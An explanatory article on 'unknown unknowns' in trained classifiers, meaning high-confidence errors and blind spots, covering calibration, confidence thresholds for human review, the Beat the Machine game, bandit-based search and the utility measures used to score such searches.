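# Unknown unknowns and blind spots in trained classifiers, and how they differ from out-of-distribution inputs

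## Classifiers, confidence scores and test data

In machine learning, one of the two main meanings of "unknown unknown" is an input that a trained classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. When such errors cluster in a group of inputs that a person could recognise and describe, such as photographs taken at night, researchers call this a blind spot. Both terms have rival definitions, and writers often confuse them with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. Distinguishing the three requires some basic concepts, starting with the classifier and its confidence score.

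### From an input to a label and a score

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a web page or a patient's record, to one class from a fixed list. The list may hold two classes or several hundred. A training procedure produces the sorting rule by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its output agrees, as far as possible, with examples that people have labelled.

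Along with the label, most classifiers output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1. In a neural network this number usually comes from a function called the softmax. The network's last layer computes one raw number, a logit, for each class. Writing the logits for K classes as z₁ to z_K, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard formula:

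$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_k \, p_k$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p. Suppose a photograph produces a logit of 3 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, p for "cat" is 20.1 divided by 21.1, or about 0.95, and the classifier outputs "cat" with that confidence.

The scores sum to 1 over the listed classes for any input. A cat-and-dog classifier that receives a photograph of a teapot still divides the whole score between "cat" and "dog", so its confidence cannot fall below 0.5. Other classifiers, such as decision trees, compute their scores differently, but people use the scores in the same way.

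### How a threshold decides what a person checks

An organisation can set a confidence threshold, accept every prediction that reaches it and send the rest to a person. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Chow formalised this "reject option" in 1970 as a trade-off between errors and rejections, in which each rejection also carries a penalty. Guo and colleagues give a medical example, in which a doctor takes over whenever a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

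Diatoms are microscopic algae whose species indicate the state of a river, but few specialists can tell the species apart. In *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 759 classes of diatom and set the confidence threshold at 0.934. In their simulation of routine monitoring, the classifier handled 66.2% of the 7,090 test images by itself and deferred the other 33.8%, about 2,400 images, to a specialist. The deferred images included every test image of three rare species. The classifier had little to go on for these species, so its confidence was low, as one would hope.

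Raising the threshold generally reduces errors among the accepted predictions but creates more work for people. The right setting depends on how harmful errors are and how much effort checks take, so *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) tests a range of thresholds to choose a policy for human oversight.

Any rule that sends a prediction to a person for review only when its confidence is below a threshold will miss wrong labels with confidence above it. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021), written for Google Research, describes a system that asks a person to verify whether a photograph shows a cat only when the system's confidence is low.

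### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts. They fit the classifier to the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or where to put the threshold. They keep the test set out of both steps so that they can use it to estimate performance on inputs the classifier has not encountered. N'gadi and colleagues divided 35,447 images into 25,522 for training, 2,835 for validation (which they call the calibration set) and 7,090 for testing.

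The estimate depends on the usual assumption, which Guo and colleagues make, that the training, validation and test sets all come from the same data distribution. A data distribution assigns a probability to every combination of input and label, such as how often white cats or black dogs turn up. In practice, researchers shuffle one large set of examples and split it into three. A test image is then new to the classifier, but each kind of image is as likely to turn up in testing as in training. The usual shorthand is "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed, where "independent" means that no draw affects any other.

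Even a random split can leave gaps in the training set. In one collection of diatom images, some species had so few specimens that the test set contained images of them and the training set contained none. A larger problem arises when the collected data differ from the inputs the classifier receives in use. This difference is called a distribution shift. It comes in several kinds, and a test set drawn from the original data cannot reveal it.

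The usual test result is accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions. In the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 40 correct predictions out of 50 make an accuracy of 80%. This is an average, and each group of inputs counts in proportion to its size. If a group makes up a share w of the test set, then

$$\text{accuracy} = w \cdot \text{accuracy in the group} + (1-w) \cdot \text{accuracy elsewhere}$$

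If a classifier is always wrong on a group that makes up 2% of the test set and is 99% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is still 97%. A reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the group exists. The diatom classifier shows a milder version of this effect. Its overall accuracy was 95%, but its macro-F1, which weights every species equally, however rare, was 90.35%.

Rare groups are also hard to find by sampling. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain any. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time on each class (the paper says "95% error rate", evidently a slip). Then 20,000 random pages include at most about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. A reviewer would have to read all 20,000 pages to find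 that one miss, including about 1,000 harmless pages that were wrongly flagged. An unusual variety of hate speech, which the classifier might miss every time, is even rarer.

### Calibration

Confidence is only a number that a formula produces, and nothing in the softmax guarantees that predictions with confidence 0.95 are right 95% of the time. A classifier for which the numbers do match is calibrated. The exact condition, for every value c between 0 and 1, is

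$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Guo and colleagues give the example that if a classifier is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration describes many predictions taken together, so whether a single label is right or wrong does not show that 0.8 was the wrong score. It also depends on the distribution of inputs, so a classifier that is calibrated for one population may not be calibrated for another.

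Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers check the condition approximately. They sort n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m) \bigr|$$

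If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, and 80 of them are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The gap is overconfidence when confidence is higher than accuracy, as it is here.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that the neural networks then in use were badly calibrated. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched for a much older five-layer design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Overconfidence still occurs, though. The diatom classifier of 2026 started with an ECE of 0.117, an average gap of nearly 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

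N'gadi and colleagues reduced it to 0.055 by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T. They chose the value that best fitted the held-out calibration images, 2.12. Dividing by a positive number keeps the largest logit the largest, so the scaling changes the confidence but not the labels or the accuracy. For the earlier photograph, with logits of 3 and 0, it lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.80. The label is still "cat", but at a threshold of 0.934 the photograph now goes to a person. If the label is wrong, the classifier still makes the same mistake, but it is no longer a confident error.

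### The white dog

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Its training data contain only black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Its features include the shape of the nose, the whiskers, the eyes and the colour of the fur, but colour alone is enough to separate the two classes. A classifier that learned the rule "black means dog, anything else means cat" would therefore get every training picture right, but it would label a photograph of a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

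None of the safeguards described so far would catch this. A test set taken from the same collection also contains only black dogs and white or brown cats, so the colour rule scores 100% on it. Confidence close to 1 on those pictures would also be well calibrated, since the classifier labels them all correctly. Once the classifier is in use, its confidence on the white dog is above the threshold, so the picture goes through without a check.

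Lakkaraju and colleagues also created this situation experimentally. They split 25,000 images of cats and dogs equally into training and test halves, then restricted the training half to black dogs and non-black cats. They left the test half unrestricted, so it could expose errors that a test set drawn from the restricted images would have missed. They then searched for mistakes among the test images that the classifier had labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65, a much lower threshold than the diatom study's 0.934. An error made with confidence 0.7 counts as confident under the first threshold, but under the second the image would go to a specialist, so a count of confident errors is hard to interpret without its threshold.

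### Where the phrase comes from

Engineers used the term "unknown unknowns" long before machine learning researchers did. The OSD Historical Office's *Adapting to Flexible Response*, an official history of Pentagon weapons buying in the 1960s, describes a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association on why military projects kept overrunning their budgets. Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, who took part in the study, distinguished known technical problems, which a contractor could price quite precisely, from "unanticipated unknowns", which nobody could price. For example, the steel brakes on the C-5A transport aircraft proved inadequate, and engineers had to develop new ones from beryllium. The same year, a US Army general, William Bunker, spoke of "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" in complex weapons, and the industry soon shortened the second term to "unk-unks".

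Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a Pentagon briefing in February 2002. When a journalist asked about reports that found no direct link between the Iraqi government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, he distinguished between known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld explains that he meant gaps in knowledge that people don't know they have, and says that he first heard a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA.

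Attenberg and colleagues placed Rumsfeld's remark at the head of their 2011 paper and applied it to classifiers. They called inputs with low confidence known unknowns and confident mistakes unknown unknowns. Drake and Rumsfeld had been describing people's ignorance, whereas this usage substitutes the classifier's confidence score for awareness. A white dog that the classifier confidently mislabels can therefore be an unknown unknown even if the developers know they left white dogs out of the training data. Other researchers later used "unknown unknowns" for whole classes about which no information was available in training, and this second sense has a separate literature.

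### Two separate questions

The white dog example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the classifier made a wrong prediction with high confidence, which it did. Answering this requires the true label, the predicted label, the confidence score and a threshold, but not the contents of the training set.

The other question is whether the input is unlike the training data. Answering it requires the training data and some measure of similarity, but not the true label or the confidence score. The answer is less clear for the white dog, because the training data had many dogs and many white animals but no white dogs. In their image experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether the images farthest from the training images would be the confident errors. This worked less well than their own search method, which didn't use the training data. They measured similarity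 by plain geometric distance between lists of image fragments. By that measure, being unlike the training data was a poor guide to being confidently wrong, though another measure might have worked better.

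## Unknown unknowns as confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues defined unknown unknowns by whether a prediction is right and how confident the classifier is in it. Once a threshold separates high confidence from low, their terms fit into a two-by-two table.

| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Known known | Unknown unknown |
| **Low confidence** | Known unknown | Known unknown |

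In this paper, a prediction with low confidence is a known unknown even if it is correct, because people can already see from the score that the answer is doubtful. The paper isn't fully consistent about this. Its explanation of what people were paid for finding errors also uses "known unknowns" for "small mistakes", which would exclude correct predictions. It also sets no threshold and treats the size of a mistake as a matter of degree, so a wrong label with confidence 0.99 is a bigger mistake than one with confidence 0.75.

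Lakkaraju and colleagues made the threshold an explicit part of the problem. They used "known unknown" only for low-confidence predictions that are wrong, so a correct prediction with low confidence has no name in their scheme. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that predict which students will fail a course. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, they returned to the wider usage and counted every low-confidence prediction as a known unknown, whether right or wrong.

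Anyone with the scores can list the known unknowns in the wider sense and send them to a person to check, but listing them in the narrower sense requires the true labels, which make the check unnecessary. The three papers agree that an unknown unknown is a wrong prediction with high confidence.

### Why checking the least certain predictions misses them

Developers often use uncertainty sampling to save on labelling costs. They sort predictions by confidence and pay people to label them, starting with the least confident, until the budget runs out. According to *How do you feel?* (2023), moderators of online hate speech often use a similar rule to decide which predictions to review. The rule makes sense if less confident predictions are wrong more often, as they usually are.

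A search that labels only low-confidence predictions cannot find confident errors. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions, 2,000 of them below the confidence threshold, and the budget covers 1,000 labels. Every label goes to a low-confidence prediction, so the search finds no confident errors, whether there are three or 500. Attenberg and colleagues complain that such methods "look exactly where we don't want to look".

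Random checks do cover confident predictions, but finding errors this way takes a lot of reading. In the hate-speech example, a person had to read about 20,000 random pages to find one missed page, whether the classifier's confidence was high or low. If only a quarter of the misses were confident, finding a confident one would take about 80,000 pages. The firm also cannot wait for the errors to come to light by themselves. Unlike a bank, whose customers complain when its classifier misses a fraudulent card payment, the firm may never find out that an advertisement ran beside a hateful page.

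A developer could also set aside every prediction below the threshold and check the rest starting with the least confident. How well this can find confident errors depends on whether confidence still separates right from wrong at high confidence levels. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) reports that searching the most uncertain predictions outperformed a more elaborate search, and takes this as a sign that the metric used to score such searches was flawed. It makes sense that the simple search did well, since even a calibrated classifier makes some confident errors, and makes more of them at confidence 0.7 than at 0.99.

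Results for a more recent system are less encouraging. VGGT is a vision model that estimates the three-dimensional layout of a scene from photographs, so it is not a classifier, but it does attach a confidence to its output. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) tested it on difficult pairs of images. The failure rate fell from 64% in the least confident quarter of the pairs to 6% in the most confident. Within each quarter, though, confidence did little to distinguish failures from successes. A randomly chosen failure had lower confidence than a randomly chosen success from the same quarter between 47% and 64% of the time, depending on the quarter, while chance would give 50%.

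### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues created a game, Beat the Machine, in which people looked for web pages that a classifier would get wrong. The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers ran the game against two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Student interns whom the researchers trusted decided what each page really contained.

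The researchers needed several attempts to design the game. At first, workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had mislabelled, but they had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours for the result. The researchers then showed them the classifier's output immediately. Workers soon discovered that harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful were much easier to find than hateful pages wrongly passed as harmless, the errors the researchers wanted. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

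The researchers responded by splitting the game into two tasks, one for each type of error. A worker on the task for missed hate speech gained nothing by submitting a page that the classifier had clearly flagged, because the system could reject it immediately. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so an error made with close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% earned proportionally less. Workers still earned a small bonus for a page that the classifier labeled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page it rated only 60% likely to be hateful.

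For comparison, the students checked pages from a stratified random sample. To draw it, the researchers divided the confidence scale into equal intervals and took the same number of pages from each. This finds more errors than a plain random sample, because it includes more low-confidence pages than ordinary web traffic would. The game still did better:

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the stratified sample | Errors among pages that players submitted |
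|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the stratified sample were near misses, where a slightly different score would have changed the label. The researchers note that they could have raised the sample's error rate by drawing more low-confidence pages, but they would have found fewer unknown unknowns.

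The table compares errors per submitted or sampled page, but the two groups did different work. Players saw the classifier's decision before submitting a page and could drop the pages it got right, whereas the students had to judge whatever pages the sample contained. The percentages exclude the hours players spent on discarded pages. The results also don't show how often such errors occur on the web, since players went looking for unusual pages. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011), a talk that covered the same project, still listed the prevalence of the newly found errors as something to measure.

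Attenberg and colleagues next tested whether the errors were isolated. They trained a new classifier using only the misclassified pages from the game, to distinguish offensive pages that the original classifier had passed from harmless ones it had flagged. The new classifier did well on held-out pages, so the errors must have had something in common. A classifier trained on the stratified sample did less well on held-out pages from that sample, and neither classifier did well on the other's pages. The researchers concluded that players had found whole areas in which the original classifier failed systematically.

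Some of that regularity may come from the players. Ipeirotis remarked that once people find a hole, such as multilingual pornography, they keep probing it. A hundred pages from one hole would be easy to learn from, even if the classifier's other confident errors were scattered. A separate classifier could learn the pattern in the errors, but Ipeirotis reported that the team could not add them to the existing classifier without making it worse.

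### Searching with a limited number of labels

In Beat the Machine, people had to think of the difficult cases themselves. Lakkaraju and colleagues used an algorithm to find them, so a person only has to label the inputs it selects. They state the problem as follows.

The classifier M is a black box that returns a label and a confidence for each input. The searcher cannot see its workings or its training data. The searcher chooses a confidence threshold τ and a critical class c, for which a wrong prediction would have serious consequences. The search covers every input in a test set D that M labeled c with confidence above τ. Any of these confident predictions that turns out to be wrong is an unknown unknown.

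To find out, the searcher queries an oracle, a source of true labels that in practice would be a person. The oracle returns the true label o(x) of an input x, at a cost between 0 and 1. A budget B limits the number of queries, and each query has a utility:

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[\,o(x) \neq c\,] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

The first term is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The number γ, also between 0 and 1, weights the cost of a label. The aim is to choose the B inputs with the largest total utility. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, every label had a cost of 1 and γ was 0.2, so finding a confident error added 0.8 to the total and checking a correct prediction subtracted 0.2. Twenty queries that uncovered five errors would have a total utility of 5 × 0.8 − 15 × 0.2 = 1.

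This version of the problem is narrower than the one the players faced, because the algorithm can find only errors already in D, while a player could bring in any page on the web.

The search has two steps. First, the algorithm sorts the candidates into groups it can describe with short conditions, such as the presence of one word and the absence of another. It favours groups whose members have similar features and confidence, because if one member is a confident error, the others may be too.

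The algorithm then decides which group to sample from, which is a multi-armed bandit problem. In the standard version, a gambler has a limited number of plays on slot machines with unknown payouts, and must divide them between machines that have paid well and those he has hardly tried. Here each group is a machine. After querying every group once, the algorithm always picks the group with the highest total of average utility so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups with few queries. Because the algorithm never queries an input twice, each query shrinks its group, and older results count for less as the group shrinks. A result from when 100 inputs remained counts half as much once only 50 are left.

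Lakkaraju and colleagues tried this on four collections, with τ at 0.65 and a budget of 20% of the candidates. Besides the cats and dogs, they used two sets of 10,000 film-related sentences, from which they removed some subgroups before training, and a set of 50,000 Amazon reviews. For the Amazon reviews, they trained classifiers on reviews of electronics and tested them on reviews of books. Confident errors were more concentrated in the algorithm's groups than in random groups of the same sizes. The entropy of their distribution, which measures how evenly they are spread, was 32–37% lower. The method's choices between groups came closest to the best possible choices on three of the four collections, but a standard bandit algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

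On the cat and dog images, the full method also beat random selection and a search that started with the least confident candidates. It did better because it often queried a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, both missing from the training data, and less often queried white cats, which the training data included.

The experiments favoured the method because it assumes that confident errors cluster in groups that the available features can describe, and in three of the four collections the researchers had created the problem by removing whole groups from the training data. The results show that the algorithm can find such clusters when they exist, but not how often they exist in ordinary classifiers.

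*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) combines the two approaches. An algorithm derives readable rules that approximate how the classifier reaches its confident predictions, and workers try to invent an example that breaks a rule. On three datasets, this method found confident errors more efficiently than the best earlier method. The error rates in all these experiments are weak evidence about classifiers built today, because the work is early (the game dates from 2011 and the bandit search from 2016) and the main results for the bandit search come from decision trees.

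### How researchers use the definition now

The definition has barely changed. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) call a prediction an unknown unknown if the label is wrong and the confidence is at least 0.65, a threshold they took from Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained two fairly small language models, BERT and Llama 2 7B, to sort text into two classes. With two classes, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so only the narrow range between 0.5 and 0.65 counts as unsure.

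To get more errors, they used software to swap words or characters in the test sentences. They added a third condition for altered sentences, that the true label must stay the same. All 100 altered sentences they read met it. On a 1,725-item test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT made 952 confident errors after word swaps and Llama 2 7B made 301. BERT's accuracy on the unaltered sentences was 82.38%, or about 304 errors at any level of confidence, so at least two-thirds of its 952 confident errors came from the alterations. Aroyo and Paritosh would exclude these, since the Google challenge they describe accepted only unmanipulated examples.

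Lippmann and colleagues then asked people, or another language model, to guess what the errors had in common and to write new training examples based on those guesses. Retraining on these examples reduced the number of confident errors in most of their tests. The paper's introduction gives the average reduction as 15.78% for examples written by people and 22.37% for those written by the language model, but its results section gives 21.68% and 23.43%.

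Other researchers count the same errors under different names. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked three chatbots to reach legal conclusions and to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. Its "High-Confidence Error Rate" is the share of all cases in which the conclusion was wrong and the rating was 9 or 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5.2. The chatbots wrote these ratings in their answers, and the ratings needn't match any probability inside the model.

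At the other extreme, *Busemann energy-based attention for emotion analysis in Poincaré discs* (2026) labels a mistaken prediction "secure wrong" if its confidence is at least 20%. The classifier chooses between many emotions, so 0.2 can be the highest score, and fewer than a quarter of its predictions reached that threshold. Of those that did, almost 55% were correct. The "secure wrong" cases made up 10.71% of the test. Comparing this figure with the 6.7% for ChatGPT would not show that the emotion classifier is the more overconfident of the two.

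### Whose ignorance?

Galici and colleagues take the second "unknown" in "unknown unknown" to mean that the model doesn't have the right answer, and the first to mean that it isn't aware of being wrong. They imagine a mathematics course in which most past students already knew the subject, so those who spent little time on the videos usually passed. A new student spends little time on them because he is struggling. The classifier confidently predicts that he will pass, so the teachers leave him alone, and he fails.

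However, a model's confidence may leave out information that the model contains. The VGGT study tested this with a probe, a small program that learns to predict failures from the model's internal features. Within the same quarters where confidence did little better than chance, the probe ranked failures below successes 82–92% of the time. Among the more confident half of the image pairs, 12.2% still failed, and these failures were unknown unknowns by the usual definition. Within that half, the probe ranked failures below successes 90.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the model's own confidence.

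Galici and colleagues had argued that training a second model to catch unknown unknowns was a poor solution. They reasoned that if it worked, developers could use the same information to improve the original classifier, and that in general both models would lack the necessary information. When they tried to predict which students would be unknown unknowns from their online behaviour and demographic details, the fit was fairly weak. The two findings are compatible because the course data didn't record how much mathematics a student already knew, whereas VGGT received both photographs and may have extracted signs of trouble that its confidence score didn't reflect. It is not yet known how often classifiers are in VGGT's position.

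Ipeirotis also had people's ignorance in mind. One of his slides defines unknown unknowns as cases in which the "classifier fails with high confidence". On another, players earn the highest reward for a confident error that "we do not know" will be an error, and only a medium reward for one that the researchers already expect. In a later interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he described asking financial analysts to come up with types of misconduct that nobody had yet caught or might anticipate. He doesn't mention confidence in that example. Those cases are unknown because they are missing from the records and perhaps from everyone's expectations.

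So "unknown unknown" can mean a wrong answer with a high score or an error that no one expected. If the developers know they left white dogs out of the training data, the white dog is an unknown unknown only in the first sense. "Confident error" is a clearer term for that sense because it doesn't imply anything about what people knew.

### Hard cases

If nobody changes the classifier after developers find a confident error, it will make the same mistake with the same confidence, so judged by its confidence score, the input is still an unknown unknown. Attenberg and colleagues, and also Ipeirotis, say that such errors become known unknowns once people have found them. That fits what the developers know but contradicts the table, where a known unknown has low confidence. In practice, finding the error still helps, even if the score doesn't change. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that developers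 could withhold the classifier's prediction whenever an input falls into a group where it has made confident errors before.

A correct but unsure prediction is never an unknown unknown, but whether it counts as a known unknown depends on the definition. If a calibrated two-class classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.6, about 60 will be right and 40 wrong. Galici and colleagues would count all 100 as known unknowns, while Lakkaraju and colleagues would count only the 40 or so errors. Anyone comparing counts of known and unknown unknowns across papers therefore has to check which definition each paper uses.

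Mistakes in the test labels cause more serious trouble. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", a classifier that confidently answers "cat" will appear to be confidently wrong. This is not an unknown unknown, because the definitions refer to the true label, but an automatic count will include it. Such cases can easily outnumber the real ones. Suppose a two-class classifier makes 10,000 confident predictions and only 50 are wrong, while 1% of the test labels are wrong at random. About 100 correct predictions will then look like errors, and roughly two-thirds of the apparent unknown unknowns will be labelling mistakes.

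Attenberg and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that nobody would dispute the truth once it was known. The Google challenge avoided it in much the same way, by asking for examples that people can interpret reliably. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest asking several people about each input when the labels come from crowd workers. A second opinion is most useful where the classifier confidently disagrees with the recorded label.

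Temperature scaling changes a classifier's scores but not its labels, so it can turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns without correcting any predictions. At the diatom researchers' temperature of 2.12, a two-class classifier's confidence of 0.79 drops to 0.65. Every error that previously had a confidence between 0.65 and 0.79 then falls below Lakkaraju and colleagues' threshold of 0.65 and becomes a known unknown. This may help an organisation that sends low-confidence cases to a person, because that person will see more of the errors, but it makes no difference to an organisation that acts on the labels without looking at the scores.

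Different types of classifier can also differ in this way. Galici and colleagues compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a neural network on data from courses where students prepared online before class. They set the threshold for high confidence at 0.75, which is 0.25 from the midpoint. The two classifiers had similar accuracy, but the random forest produced more known unknowns than unknown unknowns, and the neural network did the reverse. The number of unknown unknowns therefore depends on both how often a classifier is wrong and how high its confidence scores tend to be.

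One way to separate the two is to replace the fixed threshold with a fixed share of the predictions, as the VGGT study did when it reported the failure rate in the most confident half. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence, so the same ones stay in that half. A classifier can then reduce the number of errors in that half only by getting more of those predictions right or by giving its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions.

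## Confident errors that a calibrated classifier is expected to make

If the threshold for high confidence is 0.65, even a perfectly calibrated classifier produces unknown unknowns. It is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of exactly 0.65, and all of those errors count as unknown unknowns. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette argue that a developer learns nothing new from finding such errors, because the confidence scores already implied that they would occur.

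### The expected-error objection

When a classifier is calibrated, a share 1 − c of its predictions with confidence c are wrong, and anyone who can see the scores can plan for errors at that rate. Errors among these predictions are therefore evidence of a defect only if they occur more often than 1 − c. In that case the scores are too high, and people who relied on them took too few precautions. Maurer and Bennette conclude that a search should look for overconfidence rather than confident errors as such.

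For a set of n predictions with confidences c₁ to c_n, the number of errors to expect is

$$E[\text{errors}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - c_i)$$

A calibrated classifier is expected to make 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 errors in 1,000 predictions that all have confidence 0.95. If a person checks them all and finds 50 errors, the classifier did as well as its scores implied, although all 50 are unknown unknowns by the threshold definition. If the person finds 150, the accuracy is 85% and the overconfidence is 0.10. If the errors are independent, a calibrated classifier's count should fall between about 36 and 64 in 95% of cases, so 60 errors would be weak evidence of overconfidence, but 150 would be too many to explain by luck.

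Maurer and Bennette divide the number of errors found by the number expected and call the result the standardized discovery ratio. They adapted it from a medical statistic that compares the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number predicted from their initial risks. If 50 errors are expected, finding 50 gives a ratio of 1 and finding 150 gives a ratio of 3. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, prove that if the expected ratio for a large random sample is above 1, the classifier must be overconfident at some level of confidence. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the classifier is calibrated, since overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another.

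### Expected errors can still be costly

Suppose 1,000 patients receive the result "no tumour" with confidence 0.95. A calibrated classifier will have missed about 50 tumours, and the scores don't show which patients have them. Finding a missed tumour matters a great deal to the patient, even if it teaches the developer nothing about calibration. Bennette and colleagues accept this, and they give misdiagnosis as an example of a harmful confident error and say that people should search for such errors explicitly.

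With a calibrated classifier, serious harm from errors is mainly a reason to raise the confidence threshold for accepting predictions without a check. If a check costs k and the harm from a missed tumour is valued at L in the same units, accepting a prediction at confidence 0.95 leads to an average loss of 0.05 × L, so a check is worthwhile whenever L is more than 20 times k. A hospital that values the harm at a thousand times the cost of a check should check all 1,000 results. If it cannot afford to, a search can beat random checks only by finding predictions that are more likely to be wrong than others with the same confidence, which requires information that the confidence score leaves out.

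The objection also depends on a narrow reading of "defect". If exactly one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, a classifier that labels every page harmless with confidence 0.999 is perfectly calibrated. All its errors are expected, but it never detects any hate speech. Errors at the expected rate show that the confidence scores are accurate on average, but the classifier may still do its task badly.

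### Two ways to score a search

Lakkaraju and colleagues' search received the same reward for every confident error it found, minus the cost of labels. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that a near-duplicate of a known error earned as much reward as a new kind of error. They tried the bandit method on a classifier trained without any black cats, searching for cats it had labelled "dog". Most of the first five errors found were similar-looking tabbies near a cage. They also wanted to give more reward for errors that show how far a failing region extends, and for errors in regions with many inputs.

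Their coverage-based utility is

$$U(Q) = \sum_{x \in D} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S} \, \text{sim}(x,q), \qquad \text{sim}(x,q) = e^{-d(x,q)/\sigma}$$

Here D is the test set of confident predictions, Q is the set of inputs that a person has labelled, and S is the set of confident errors in Q. For each test input x, the formula takes the similarity between x and the most similar error found so far. This similarity is 1 when the distance d between the two is zero and falls towards 0 as d grows, at a rate set by σ. The formula multiplies the similarity by c_x, the classifier's confidence on x, and adds up the results over all x in D. The total is 0 until the search finds an error. A second error right beside the first adds little, because the inputs around it are already very similar to a known error.

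Maurer and Bennette noticed that most of the confidence in this sum comes from an error's neighbours. Suppose a search finds an error with confidence 0.7, and ten test inputs with confidence 0.95 each have a similarity of 0.8 to it. The error adds 0.7 and its neighbours add 10 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 7.6, for a total of 8.3. An isolated error with confidence 0.99 adds only 0.99. A search can therefore score well by collecting many errors just above the threshold, which are the easiest to find and the least surprising.

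They tested this on four datasets of film sentences, Amazon reviews and pet photographs, the same kinds of data that earlier work had used. From each dataset they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 points and allowed each search 100 queries. Querying the least certain points above the threshold scored higher on the coverage utility than the search that Bansal and Weld had built for it. That search estimates the error rate in each cluster of inputs and always picks the input with the largest expected gain.

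Bansal and Weld had found the opposite, with their search beating the least-certain strategy on all four datasets. The two experiments used different image classifiers and test sets of different sizes, and either difference could explain the disagreement. When Bennette and colleagues repeated the comparison on three image datasets, both strategies did well on the coverage utility, largely by finding errors at the lower end of the confidence range. It remains unclear which search is better, but there is fairly good evidence that the utility gives a lot of credit for expected errors.

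Maurer and Bennette proposed a replacement, the facility-locations utility:

$$W(Q) = \sum_{q \in S} \log \frac{1}{1-c_q} \; - \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x \in D} \min_{q \in S} \, d(x,q)$$

The name comes from the problem of choosing where to build warehouses, in which a planner weighs the reward for each new site against customers' distance from the nearest one. Here the discovered errors are the warehouses and the n test inputs are the customers. The first sum rewards each error according to its confidence. If errors at confidence c occur at the rate 1 − c, finding one takes 1/(1 − c) checks on average, which is 20 checks at confidence 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The logarithm reduces these to rewards of about 3.0 and 4.6, so the search doesn't use its whole budget on extremely rare errors. The other sum is the average distance from a test input to the nearest discovered error, and subtracting it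 favours errors that are spread out.

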